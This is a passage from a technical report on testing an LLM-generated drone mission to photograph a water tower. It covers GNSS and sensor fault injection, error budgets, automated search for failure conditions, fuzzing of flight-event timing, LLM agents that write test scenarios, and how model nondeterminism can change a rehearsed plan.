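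| Slow drift | A position that moves gradually away from the true one | Follows the drift |
| Sudden jump | A position some distance away | Rejects a large jump at first, but may accept it later |
| Reflections | An error that changes as the drone moves | Follows small errors and may reject large ones |
| Interference | No position, a wrong one or a deliberate fake | Depends on how plausible the readings are |

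A simulation with satellite navigation (GNSS) switched off tests only total loss. In its default mode, PX4 may respond with a failsafe that stops the mission, according to PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)*. Its dead-reckoning mode can let the drone continue using other sensors, such as a camera that measures movement over the ground. This mode is experimental in version 1.17, and the drone may jerk when GNSS returns.

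ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a failsafe that, by default, lands the drone when the filter's results are poor for any two of position, velocity and compass for one second. A pilot is supposed to steer during the landing, but an unattended flight has no pilot ready to do so. If nobody steers, a drone with the drag and weight of Huang's racing drone would drift about 100 m while descending from 30 m at 1 m/s in an 8 m/s wind.

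Even brief faults can end a mission. In the forum thread *Failsafe Triggered*, a user traced a blind landing to short dips in GNSS quality. During the dips, PX4 discarded readings until it had gone five seconds without a usable one.

After a sudden jump, ArduPilot's filter may reject the new readings at first, but if they continue for about seven seconds, it resets the estimate to match them. Suppose the drone is hovering 15 m from the tower's centre when its reported position jumps 10 m away from the tower. Once the filter resets, the autopilot flies the drone 10 m towards the tower to get back to the waypoint, and the drone hits the wall. The failsafe might not act, because a jump in position alone affects only one of the three measures.

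A slow drift is harder to detect because each reading is close to the last. Before take-off, PX4 requires the reported position of a stationary drone to drift at less than 0.1 m/s. A drift of 0.09 m/s would pass this check. Over 60 seconds of hovering, it could move the drone 5.4 m, which is more than its 5 m margin.

*GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026) distinguishes two ways that reflected signals cause distance errors. In multipath reception, the receiver picks up both the direct signal and a reflection, and the measured distance to the satellite can be too long or too short. In non-line-of-sight reception, only the reflection arrives, so the measured distance is too long. *Geometrical portrait of Multipath error propagation in GNSS Direct Position Estimation* (2025) found that, with an experimental receiver method, a single reflected signal with 39.7 m of extra distance put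 the position off by 46.1 m.

The water tower itself could cause such errors. At the lowest photo point, the drone is 10 m from the wall and 25 m below the top. There, the tower blocks a strip of sky about 39 degrees wide and up to 68 degrees above the horizon. A signal that reflects off the wall could travel up to about 20 m farther than a direct one.

Interference includes jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals, and spoofing, which imitates them to produce a false position. Interference can also be accidental. ArduPilot's guide shows the log of a real flight in which a nearby radio tower probably caused false positions and velocities, and the drone switched to landing. Water towers often carry antennas, so the operator should check for transmitters.

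### Injecting GNSS faults

PX4's *System Failure Injection* lists three GNSS faults, called "off", "stuck" and "wrong". "Stuck" repeats the last position. In the newest documentation, "wrong" changes the reported fix quality and jamming status but not the position. PX4's page on simulated failsafes instead describes "wrong" as an offset of about 111 km, so the operator has to find out what the installed version does. Neither effect of "wrong" resembles a drift of a few metres. PX4 may also accept a command for a fault that the simulator never applies.

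ArduPilot's *Complete Parameter List* includes settings for simulating GNSS position offsets, velocity errors, delays and jamming. The noise and drift settings affect only altitude, so a script has to create horizontal drift by raising the position offset in small steps. Parrot's simulator accepts a formula for the position, which could also create horizontal drift.

ArduPilot's simulated drone must use its normal filter for these tests. One test option, `AHRS_EKF_TYPE` 10, copies the exact position from the simulator, so sensor faults have no effect on the position estimate.

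### What default sensor models leave out

A common IMU model adds random noise and a slowly wandering bias to the exact values. *UWB Meets Crazyflow* (2026) and *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) both use this model, and the latter supplies noise values measured on two real IMUs. Several kinds of real error are missing from it:

| Missing from the model | Possible effect on the flight |
|---|---|
| Vibration | The estimated height moves away from the true height |
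| Temperature | Gyroscope bias changes as the sensor warms up |
| Magnetic interference | Current in nearby wires gives a false compass heading |
| Installation errors | A tilted compass or camera points the wrong way throughout the flight |
| Correlated faults | One cause disturbs several sensors at once |
| Camera glare and blur | The drone is in the right place, but the picture is useless |

Real aircraft need protection from some of these errors. The ArduPilot drone in *LIVE-RIS* (2026) has three IMUs, two of them on a temperature-controlled board that isolates them from vibration. Its builders also tuned the drone's filters to the vibration they measured in flight. ArduPilot's simulator can add vibration, but the tester has to choose the frequency and strength.

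Strong wind can cause errors in the compass and barometer at the same time. It makes the motors draw more current, which can disturb the compass, and it can change the air pressure at the barometer. In a real flight reported in *ROSplane 2.0* (2025), altitude errors were much larger than horizontal ones, partly because wind affected the cabin pressure. A simulator that generates each sensor's error separately will rarely produce large compass and barometer errors together.

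Testers also need to model camera errors. *OrthoTrack* (2026) added slow drift, motor vibration and motion blur to its simulated flights to make them more realistic. Russell Bernal and colleagues warn that wear and calibration drift in a camera mount can give a false camera angle. For the tower, a person still has to check the pictures for glare.

Some simulations also assume very small GNSS errors. *Realtime Wind Estimation using Low Cost Quadrotor Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2026) models a receiver with a rated accuracy of 2.0 m, meaning half its readings should fall within 2 m of the true position. If errors are equally likely in every direction, that implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 m along each axis, but the simulation used 0.1 m on the grounds that the flight path was small.

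### The Phoenix flights without GNSS

*Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Mansoorali Amiri, November 2026) shows how far a drone can drift while its own data look consistent. The simulated drone, Phoenix, started from a known point with GNSS switched off and had to land within 25 m of a target 2,385 m away. It navigated with an IMU, a compass, a barometer and an airspeed sensor.

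In three flights over the full route, the drone landed 21.6 m, 7.3 m and 31.6 m from the target, so the third flight failed. Late in that flight, the navigation software estimated that the drone was 0.5 m from the target when the true distance was 24 m. The software's short-term predictions did not reveal the miss, which showed up only in the simulator's exact record. In 95% of cases the predictions matched the software's later estimates to within 1.3 cm, but those estimates were themselves wrong by up to 26.9 m in 95% of the records.

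Amiri lists what these SITL tests could not show:

- The simulated sensors did not fully reproduce temperature, vibration, installation errors or electromagnetic interference. The IMU had basic noise, but artificial gyroscope drift was off.
- The tests only switched GNSS off. They included no jamming or spoofing.
- They did not cover failures of sensors, motors or communications.
- All three flights used one aircraft design and one route, and their conditions did not match, so they cannot give a failure rate.

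Errors of this size also occur in real flight. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* reports typical errors of 27 m and 31 m in two flights of about 1 km without GNSS, when the drone worked out its position by adding up its estimated movements. Matching the ground below to a height map reduced the errors to 6 m and 10 m.

### How simulated errors compare with measured ones

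Few studies have measured how closely simulated GNSS and IMU errors match real ones. In *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors*, Mahajan, Unjhawala and colleagues (2024) made 40 test drives with a small ground vehicle and repeated them in simulation. They fed the real and simulated readings to the same estimator and scored the difference between the resulting speed errors, with 0 meaning that the errors had the same size and pattern.

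| Simulated sensor | Difference from reality |
|---|---|
| IMU with noise and drift, combined with real GNSS data | 0.021 |
| GNSS with random-walk noise, where each error builds on the last | 0.043 |
| GNSS with unrelated random noise | 0.155 |

Random-walk noise was therefore much more realistic than unrelated noise. AirSim's GNSS model adds no horizontal position noise, yet its speed errors were closest in size to the real ones. Mahajan and colleagues suggest this was because their real receiver was accurate to 3 cm. An ordinary drone receiver can be wrong by metres, so the result doesn't justify leaving out noise. A ground vehicle also lacks propeller vibration.

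Two other comparisons suggest that models reproduce typical errors better than extreme ones. *NLOS-Aware TDOA-Based UAV Localization* (2026) tested a model of a different radio-positioning method against five drone flights. At the narrowest signal bandwidth, the model predicted a median error of 77 m, but the measured median was 117 m. The model also did not reproduce the largest errors.

The other comparison, in *Improving GNSS Positioning in Challenging Urban Areas by Digital Twin Database Correction* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured an average satellite-navigation error of 41 m for a receiver carried along a narrow street in Hong Kong. Using a digital twin to predict and correct for signal reflections from buildings halved the average error to 20 m, but the largest error stayed at about 63 m. A digital twin can therefore help identify a bad site for satellite navigation, but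 it cannot set a reliable upper limit on the error.

### What position errors do to the tower mission

If a plan assumes exact positions, the drone can photograph the wrong face of the tower. Suppose the operator wants a picture of a crack directly in front of the planned point, and a GNSS error puts the drone 8 m to one side of that point. If the camera points in the planned direction and has a 60-degree field of view, the picture misses the crack and shows another part of the wall. The autopilot's log would still place the drone at the planned point.

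A compass error can also spoil the photo when the drone is in the right position. At 15 m from the tower, a heading error of 15 degrees aims the camera 4 m to one side of the tower's centre.

A failsafe can interrupt the mission in a way the plan's author never considered. QGroundControl, a ground-control program, lists ArduPilot failsafes for poor position estimates, excessive vibration and crashes. If one of them lands the drone beside the tower, the drone will be 1.5 km from the pad, perhaps on a road. A mission program that takes pictures at fixed times could keep running and report that it had finished. The model's prompt should therefore describe the aircraft's failsafes, and the mission program should stop when a failsafe takes over.

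### An error budget for the tower

The photo points are 5 m outside the 10 m limit. Suppose the standard deviations towards or away from the tower are 2.5 m for navigation, 1 m for the map and 0.5 m for the autopilot's control of the drone. If the errors are independent, they combine as:

√(2.5² + 1² + 0.5²) = 2.7 m

Two standard deviations are 5.5 m, which exceeds the margin. If the errors also average zero and follow a normal distribution, the drone has about a 3.4% chance of being closer to the tower than the limit allows at a photo point. For the earlier plan, with a leg 10.6 m from the tower, the chance would be about 41% at the closest point.

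| Change to the assumptions | Combined standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 m | 5.5 m |
| Survey reduces the map error to 0.1 m | 2.6 m | 5.1 m |
| Navigation error is 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 2.7 m |
| Navigation error is 0.03 m | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |

Surveying the tower more accurately hardly helps, because navigation causes most of the error. PX4's developers consider 0.8 m typical for the error that a standard receiver reports. The 0.03 m figure is for a receiver that uses corrections from a nearby base station, a method called real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning. Without better navigation, the drone would have to stay at least 15.5 m away to allow for two standard deviations, or 18.2 m for three.

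All these figures hold only if errors average zero, but a reflected signal can shift the measured position in the same direction throughout a hover. With a constant error of 3 m towards the tower, the chance of breaking the limit rises from 3.4% to about 23%. The budget also does not cover total GNSS loss, large jumps in position or spoofing.

### A fault-injection procedure

1. Load the aircraft's failsafe settings, because PX4 disables some failsafes by default in SITL. In PX4, also set `SYS_FAILURE_EN` to allow fault injection.
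2. Start each fault at a chosen stage of the mission, such as halfway to the tower, during a hover or on the way home. Shift the reported position away from the tower, so that the autopilot steers the drone towards it.
3. Check the log to confirm that the fault took effect.
4. Use the simulator's exact record to judge the flight. In every test, the drone must stay at least 10 m from the tower's centre.

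| Fault to inject | When and how long | What else counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Short GNSS loss | Three seconds during a hover | The drone completes the mission |
| Lasting GNSS loss or jamming | From halfway out, then in a separate run from the first hover | The expected failsafe acts, the drone lands in an approved area, and the program reports failure |
| Jumps of 10 m and 50 m | For 3 and 10 seconds at the tower | The drone completes the mission or the expected failsafe acts |
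| Drift of 0.05 and 0.1 m/s | Throughout the hovers | The pictures show the right part of the tower |
| Position error that changes as the drone moves | Within 30 m of the tower | The pictures show the right part of the tower |
| Frozen compass | Just before a turn towards the tower | The camera points at the tower, or the program reports failure |
| Barometer drift | From take-off | The drone stays within 1 m of each photo height |
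| Vibration at the strength measured on the aircraft | Throughout the flight | The drone completes the mission |

The operator should then repeat the most serious tests with strong wind and a second sensor fault. The operator must fully reset the simulator after each run.

The tower plan would probably fail the test with a ten-second, 10 m jump, and rewriting its waypoints at the same distance from the wall would not help. The operator could move the photo points further out, add a sensor that measures the distance to the wall, or keep a pilot watching.

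### When simulation needs real data or hardware

Recorded flight data is necessary when the test result depends on the aircraft's real vibration, temperature or magnetic interference. The operator can replay the recorded sensor readings through the filter and compare its position estimate with an accurate reference position. In the *ROSplane 2.0* flight, an RTK receiver supplied the reference position, and the filter did not use its readings. PX4 does not support replaying logs recorded with several filters, so the recording flight should use only one.

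Replaying real flight data can reveal faults that a standard noise model would miss. *Equivariant Symmetries for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) replayed a quadcopter flight with a faulty accelerometer, and ArduPilot's filter produced a good estimate from that sensor only with special settings. Replay can show that the filter would have been 8 m off, but not where the drone would then have flown, because the recorded flight cannot change in response to a new estimate.

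HITL is necessary when the result could depend on the flight computer. For example, running several filters at once may overload its processor. To test the effects of real vibration and heat, the operator needs a supervised flight with the mission's camera and battery on board, first in an open field and then at a safe distance from the tower.

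## Searching for conditions that make the mission fail

So far, testers have chosen each bad condition by hand, such as a headwind on the way home or a 10 m jump in position at the tower. A plan can pass all those tests and still fail in conditions nobody thought to try. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, four simulated PX4 drones flew past two obstacles, with only a small shift of one obstacle between layouts. Two drones kept a safe distance, one flew too close and one crashed. A tester who had run only one of the safe flights would have had no warning of the danger.

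Those drones steered around obstacles by camera, so a small change could send them along a different path. The tower drone flies straight legs and should behave more steadily, but several mild problems can still add up. Suppose the plan puts the three photo points one above another, 15 m from the tower's centre:

| Conditions at a photo point | Closest approach | Margin above 10 m |
|---|---|---|
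| No errors and no gusts | 15.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Tower 1 m closer than mapped | 14.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Position error of 3 m towards the tower | 12.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Gust that pushes the drone 1.5 m towards the tower | 13.5 m | 3.5 m |
| All three problems together | 9.5 m | −0.5 m |

A mission plan can pass every test of a single problem and still fail when several problems occur together. Software can search for such combinations by flying the same plan hundreds of times in simulation, varying the problems each time.

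### Testing the mission or the autopilot

Most published searches look for faults in the autopilot or other flight software. The tester reuses a few simple missions, changes the surroundings and reports any failure to the software's developers. An operator testing a mission generated by a language model needs to keep the plan, autopilot and site fixed and vary the flight conditions. A failure then leads to a new plan or a stricter limit on when the drone may fly.

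Few studies search for conditions that make a generated mission fail. Astu and colleagues ran each of their longer missions ten times, but the model wrote new programs for every run. Their results therefore measure how reliably the model produces a good program more than how well one program performs under different conditions.

The search methods work for both purposes, but findings from one often don't apply to the other. For example, a weakness in camera-based obstacle avoidance matters little for a waypoint mission that doesn't use that feature.

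### What to vary for the tower flight

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Tower position | Up to 1 m from the map, in any direction |
| Steady wind at flight height | 0 to 6 m/s, from any direction |
| Gust | Up to 6 m/s above the steady wind, starting at any time |
| Error in the measured position | Up to 3 m, in any direction |
| Usable battery energy | 60 to 70 Wh |
| Interruption | None, a pause, an order to return or a lost radio link, at any stage |

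The range searched for each condition should come from a measurement or a flight limit. The 3 m position error, for example, suits a receiver with a typical error of 0.8 m. If the operator will cancel the flight in winds above 6 m/s, a failure at 12 m/s is no reason to reject the plan.

The software should store the exact conditions of every flight so that the operator can repeat a failure. *UAV Testing Competition Dataset*, a collection of PX4 simulation records, is a useful example. It stores the wind's average speed, direction and gusts, the position and size of each obstacle, and autopilot settings such as the acceptance radius, which is how close the drone must get to a waypoint for the autopilot to count it as reached. A large radius could let the drone turn away before it gets to a photo point.

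### Random variation and grids

The simplest method draws a random value for every condition before each flight. It is easy to set up and can stop at any time, but it often misses rare failures. If 1% of the permitted combinations make the plan fail, 100 random flights have only a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

Some knowledge of the task helps the search find failures. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) describes tests with two obstacles in the path of a simulated drone. The generator first chose broad categories, such as a narrow or wide passage, and then random numbers within them, which avoided hundreds of nearly identical layouts. The drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 265 of 2,716 flights, or about 10%. The researchers expect that purely random placement would have produced far fewer close approaches.

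A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. Using two values for each of the six tower conditions takes 2⁶ = 64 flights, or 38 minutes at 36 seconds each, while using ten takes a million flights and more than a year. The smaller grid can test the extremes quickly, but if it starts the gust at only two moments, both could miss the drone's closest approach to the tower.

### Search that follows a danger score

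A search can use the results of earlier flights to choose the next conditions. A plain pass gives it nothing to follow, so it needs a danger score that distinguishes a comfortable pass from a narrow one. For clearance at the tower, the score can be the robustness described earlier, the closest distance minus 10 m. The search tries to make this number as low as possible:

1. Draw 20 random sets of conditions from the permitted ranges.
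2. Fly the saved plan once under each set and compute the score.
3. Keep the five sets with the lowest scores.
4. Make 20 new sets. Create most of them by changing one or two values in a kept set, and draw the rest at random.
5. Replace any set that falls outside the ranges or could not occur at the site.
6. Fly the plan under the new sets and keep the five lowest scores among all sets so far.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the search has used its budget, for example 300 flights.
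8. Fly the worst sets several more times to find out how often they fail.

The random sets in step 4 matter because a search can settle on one bad set of conditions and miss a worse one. At 36 seconds each, 300 simulated flights take three hours. Missions that call the model during flight have to run at normal speed, so 300 six-minute flights take 30 hours and incur model fees.

Each requirement needs its own search, because the wind that wastes the most energy may not push the drone towards the tower. The score used in each search should change gradually. For example, the angle between the camera's aim and the tower shows how close the drone came to missing the tower, which a true-or-false check of whether the tower is in the picture does not.

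A badly chosen score can lead the search away from danger. The flights in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* came from Surrealist, a tool that moves, turns and resizes box-shaped obstacles. With two obstacles, the main part of its score is:

score = smallest value of (distance to obstacle 1 + distance to obstacle 2) during the flight

A search that minimises the sum of the drone's distances to two obstacles favours narrow gaps between them. A drone that passes 3 m from both scores 6, while one that passes 0.5 m from one and 12 m from the other scores 12.5. The search would therefore prefer the first flight, even though it is safer. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a better measure for finding collisions.

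The newer version of Surrealist also looks for unpredictable behaviour by flying each layout nine times and lowering the score if the paths differ greatly. The same check could help with the tower, because a plan that behaves differently in identical conditions is worth examining more closely.

### The UAV Testing Competition

Since 2024, a yearly competition has compared tools that search for dangerous drone flights. Its organisers include the software-testing conference ICST. They fix the drone model, its firmware and the mission, and entrants choose the position and size of the obstacles. The competition tests PX4-Avoidance, software that uses a camera to steer a PX4 drone around obstacles.

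A flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. An earlier study proposed this distance for a drone of a particular size, so other drones may need a different one. The organisers fly each scored test three times and award 5 points for a distance below 0.25 m, 2 points up to 1 m and 1 point up to 1.5 m. The score for the test is then:

test score = 10 × average points ÷ (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes)

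A four-minute flight that earns 5 points scores 3.1 with two obstacles but only 1.4 with three. The formula therefore rewards simple tests, which also make a failure easier to explain.

In 2025, danger counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the variety of the obstacle layouts for one-quarter. The tool from *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, described earlier, won overall. It put one wall across the route and another at a right angle to it, which forced the drone into an S-shaped path, and chose the remaining details largely at random. Its rough simulator used the real path planner but left out the flight controller and most of the drone's dynamics.

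A more elaborate entry did worse. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes a tool that used Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error, to place obstacles. Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the results for the three missions used every year:

| 2025 entry | Tests submitted | Dangerous flights among those scored | Variety of layouts (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 114 | 24 of 57 | 0.82–0.87 |
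| PALM | 216 | 40 of 60 | 0.42–0.57 |
| TGen-UQ | 17 | 2 of 17 | 0.89–1.00 |

A test generator can't be judged only by how much danger it finds or only by how varied its layouts are. PALM produced the most dangerous flights of the three but ranked last, partly because many of its layouts were alike. TGen-UQ had the most varied layouts, which is easier with only 17 tests, but found little danger.

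The 2026 rules based half the score on danger and split the rest between obstacle variety and flight-path variety. In the recalculated results, a tool called Intelligent-UAV-Gen came first among the entrants, with 43 dangerous flights out of 56. Another tool, TLQD, produced by far the most varied paths, but only 21 of its 60 scored flights were dangerous.

### Predicting dangerous flights with a neural network

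A surrogate model predicts the result of a simulation without running it, which takes less computation. Shrinah and colleagues published one in November 2026. It is a small neural network that takes ten numbers describing the size, position and angle of two obstacles and predicts how close the drone will come to them. They trained it on flights along one straight route. For a new mission, the software shifts and rotates the layout so that one leg of the route matches that straight line.

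The method has three phases:

1. Generate batches of layouts for 100 rounds and keep those with the smallest predicted distances.
2. Generate new batches for another 100 rounds. Swap in layouts that make the collection more varied, provided the network predicts a distance below 1.5 m.
3. Fly the remaining layouts in the full simulator.

The method produced 375 dangerous flights in 900 simulations (42%), compared with about 10% for the random generator. Under the competition's rules, it would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026.

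Those percentages leave out the 2,716 simulated flights used to train and validate the network, so the actual saving is smaller. Including them, the method used 3,616 flights to produce the 375 dangerous ones. At its measured rate, the random generator would have needed about 3,840 to produce as many. That rate comes from a different mission, so the comparison is rough, but a surrogate is mainly worth training when testers reuse it on many missions.

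The network's predictions were also less accurate on new missions. The typical error was 0.5 m on the training route but 0.71 to 1.46 m on the competition's missions, and the top of that range is almost as large as the danger threshold. The error was greatest when the drone crossed the obstacle area two or three times, which never happened on the straight training route. Shrinah and colleagues flew only layouts the network had selected, so the results don't show how many dangerous ones it discarded.

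A surrogate can therefore help choose which flights to simulate, but its predictions are not enough to approve a mission. The tower operator hardly needs one, since even 900 full simulations would take only nine hours.

### Changing when things go wrong

Whether an event causes a failure can depend on its timing. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an ArduPilot fault that appeared when the motion sensors failed during the last 2 m of a landing. The autopilot tried to fly home on satellite navigation, which was too imprecise for a climb so close to the ground, and the drone crashed. The same response would have been safe at normal height.

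Simulating sensor failures at every possible moment is impractical. A drone with seven sensors that reads them 1,000 times a second has (2⁷ − 1) × 1,000 = 127,000 combinations of sensor failure and time in each second. The six-minute tower flight has about 46 million. Taylor and colleagues therefore injected failures around changes of flight mode, such as the change from cruising to landing, because each mode runs different code. Their method found 2.4 times as many unsafe conditions per simulation as a leading statistical method, and it led them to ten previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4.

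#### How SaFUZZ works

Fuzzing means giving software many unusual inputs to see whether it behaves incorrectly. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, published at the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, describes SaFUZZ, which fuzzes the events in a drone flight and their timing. The researchers used it on Drone Response, their own search-and-rescue system. Its program runs on a computer aboard the drone and controls PX4 from outside, much as a program written by a language model could.

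A person first lists the possible stages of flight, events, weather and delays. For each test, SaFUZZ picks a valid combination, such as a pilot taking control 700 milliseconds after take-off begins. It starts a simulated mission, waits for the chosen stage and sends the event after the chosen delay. A decision tree then labels the test as passed, failed or invalid. Building the tree took about six hours, plus an hour or two of corrections.

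| What the tests covered | Tests | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot taking control at different stages | 3,600 | 10 |
| Orders to hold, land or return, with wind and sensor disturbances | 6,480 | 56 |
| Geofence responses combined with pilot commands | 1,080 | 11 |
| Total | 11,160 | 77 |

The tests took 248 hours on one eight-core computer. Only 0.7% of the runs failed, so a few runs could easily have missed every fault.

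SaFUZZ grouped the 77 failed runs into 11 failure cases and ran more tests around each one to isolate its cause. In one case, the system ignored a pilot's command to take control during take-off. This happened in all 20 runs when the command came within a second, in 65% when it came after one to five seconds, and in none when it came after five to ten seconds. The development team had not known that the command worked only after the onboard program had taken over steering from PX4's initial take-off mode.

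The system's lead architect helped review all 11 cases. Seven were faults in how the system moved between states, and one was a PX4 fault that could stop the motors from disarming after landing. The other three were false alarms. PX4 treats a hover command as a switch to its position mode, and the decision tree did not account for this.

#### What the team and the real drone showed

The researchers ran SaFUZZ on a copy of the software from January 2024 and compared its findings with 18 months of normal development. In that time, the team ran thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights but found only one of the eight faults, in which a hovering drone did not land when commanded to.

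The comparison is strong evidence that ordinary testing can miss timing faults. However, it relied on a keyword search of code changes and on the architect's knowledge, so it could have overlooked a fault that the team fixed by accident. The researchers' close knowledge of the system would also have helped them choose what to test, so an outsider might find fewer faults.

The field tests mentioned earlier covered six of the failures, with a safety pilot ready to intervene:

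| Failure in simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|
| The drone ignores an order to land while hovering | Recurred: it began to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
| The drone ignores the pilot during take-off | Recurred |
| The drone switches rapidly between landing and program control | Recurred: it nearly crashed before the pilot intervened |
| The drone ignores an order to return during take-off | Recurred |
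| The drone ignores the pilot after a geofence breach triggers a return | Did not recur |
| The drone ignores the pilot after a geofence warning | Did not recur |

The researchers left out a failure caused by satellite-navigation noise, which they could not control outdoors, and the disarming fault, which was too risky to test.

Timing, along with the inaccurate simulated geofence, may help explain why two failures did not recur. The simulator could send a command at an exact moment, but the pilot had to wait for a colleague to announce each stage. The real geofence also often acted earlier than expected. A tower operator who relies on a geofence should therefore also test it on a supervised real flight.

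### Language models that write the scenarios

The other methods can only vary conditions that someone has listed. A language model can suggest new ones. Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, built AutoSimTest, which divides the work among four agents, or language models with separate tasks:

1. The scenario agent looks up relevant cases among 205 reports of drone incidents and describes an environment, a mission and the properties to test.
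2. After a person has approved the description, the environment agent writes the simulator's settings.
3. The mission agent writes the flight plan.
4. The analysis agent reads plots of the flight data and reports problems.

Software checks the second and third agents' output against simple rules, such as a maximum wind speed of 50 mph and a maximum height of 400 feet.

Two of the researchers judged all 25 scenarios from one test to be relevant and useful, and every script passed the rule checks. Those checks covered the format and values of the scripts, which were for imaginary drone systems, so they don't show that all 25 would have flown. In a separate demonstration, the agents produced a city surveillance mission that ran in both AirSim and ArduPilot's simulator.

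Many of the scenarios set similar tasks in different surroundings, such as avoiding obstacles over a flood and avoiding obstacles in smoke. The researchers call this a "Similar Flavor." AirSim could not simulate some scenarios, including a river rescue that needed a drowning person who moved realistically.

The analysis agent found the fault in all seven flight logs that contained a deliberate sensor failure. The test included no healthy logs, so it doesn't show how often the agent would report a fault that isn't there. AutoSimTest used a small model from 2024, and current models would probably write better scenarios and analyses, but the simulator would still lack a realistic river.

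A scenario can also run without matching its description. *AURORA* (2026), a system for joint simulations of drones and road traffic, measures whether each requested condition occurred during the run and repairs the part that failed. A script can check that a gust requested at the second photo point arrived while the drone was there.

Language models can also search the autopilot's code for flaws. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one agent to suggest possible faults in the code, a second to write and run simulator tests, and a third to check the logs. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and confirmed 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot.

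One of these flaws could affect the tower mission. If someone changes the recorded home altitude during a PX4 flight, the drone keeps flying to the old target height, but the autopilot checks its arrival against the new one, so it may never count the waypoint as reached. Correcting the home altitude by several metres on the way to the tower could leave the drone waiting at the first photo point until its battery ran low. The operator can add this event to the search and forbid changes to the home position during the mission.

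In that work, GPT-5.4 identified the altitude flaw in all three trials when given only the relevant pieces of code, but none of the four models tested found it when given the full source files.

### Dealing with unrealistic failures

A search often produces strange conditions because it keeps whatever lowers the score. The 2025 competition winner used walls 20 m high and 2 m thick, at right angles in the drone's path. They help expose weaknesses in obstacle avoidance, but the tower site has nothing like them.

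Limits on individual values don't rule out unrealistic combinations. AutoSimTest's rules would allow the model to combine a 50 mph wind with thick fog, although the two rarely occur together. For the tower, the operator can draw wind speed, direction and gusts together from past weather records instead of choosing each separately.

When a failure looks unrealistic, the operator should check whether the conditions could occur within the flight limits and whether the simulator models them properly. If both are true, the plan or the limits need to change. If the failure depends on a part of the simulator that may be inaccurate, such as the geofence, the operator should test for it on the real aircraft before rewriting the plan.

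An operator can easily reject too many failures as unrealistic. Before the Arizona accident, a scenario in which a crane rose into a drone's path within three hours of a scan showing no obstacles might have looked contrived. The operator should keep a record of every rejected failure and the reason for rejecting it, so that someone else can question the decision.

After any change to the plan, the operator should simulate the saved failure cases again and then run a new search, because the new route may have a different weak point that the old cases would not reveal.

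### What coverage can mean

Coverage is the share of possible situations that a set of tests includes, and it depends on what the tester counts. Counting different inputs, such as obstacle layouts, can be misleading. Under the 2026 competition rules, Shrinah and colleagues' method had the most varied obstacles on all three missions but ranked third or fourth out of four for varied flight paths, because many different layouts made the drone do much the same thing.

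For the tower, counting combinations of stage, event and timing is more informative. The flight has nine stages: take-off, the trip out, three hovers, two climbs between them, the trip back and landing. Suppose the operator tests five events: a pause, an order to return, a lost radio link, loss of satellite navigation and a low battery. Starting each event early, midway and late in each stage takes 9 × 5 × 3 = 135 flights, or about 81 minutes of simulation.

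Two events can also interact. Testing every pair of different events within the same stage, with three start times for each event, takes 9 × 10 × 9 = 810 flights, or about eight hours. The operator could run these overnight and report which combinations the drone passed.

Even a complete set covers only the events on the list. These 945 flights would not reveal the altitude flaw that Liang and colleagues found, because none of them changes the home position. Incident reports, new autopilot bug reports and people who know the site can suggest events to add.

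## Making sure the plan flown is the plan rehearsed

Simulation results apply only to the exact plan tested, flown with the same autopilot version, settings and site data. Any of these can change between the last rehearsal and take-off, often without anyone intending to change the mission.

| What changes | Example at the tower | Does reading the plan back from the drone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
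| The operator asks the model again | The first answer stacks the photo points on one side; the second spreads them around the tower | Yes |
| Someone converts or edits the plan | A program rounds latitudes to four decimal places and moves a photo point by up to 5.6 m | Yes |
| The aircraft reads altitudes in another frame | 210 m above sea level becomes 210 m above the pad | Yes, if the comparison includes the frame |
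| Home position, parameters or firmware differ | The drone takes off from a road 8 m below the pad, so every photograph is 8 m too low | No |
| The site or weather changes | The wind rises from 4 to 8 m/s, which cuts the energy left at landing from 41 to 8 Wh | No |
| The model issues new commands in flight | It decides to photograph the far side and flies there in a straight line | No |
| The network delays a message | A program on the ground orders a stop 20 m from the tower, but with a one-second delay the drone starts braking at 10 m | No |

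A model asked for the same plan again may give a different answer. Many models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and at zero they should always choose the most likely one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why even that doesn't guarantee identical answers. A provider's server often processes one user's request in a batch with others, and a different batch can slightly change the arithmetic, which can change the word chosen when two are almost equally likely.

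*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and Meta's llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Both are small, old models, but newer models may not let users set the temperature. GPT-5 does not, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), which ran it three times on the same task. Its success rate stayed close to 96%, although individual answers could differ. If a model generates the plan again after the simulation, the new plan may therefore differ from the one rehearsed, even if the model is just as reliable each time.

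Ground software can also change a plan after the operator last looked at it. SPH Engineering's *Determination of AMSL flight height* describes a planning program that needs the take-off point's height above sea level to calculate altitudes. The program fills in this height when the operator selects a home point for ArduPilot, or when the mission uploads for other autopilots.

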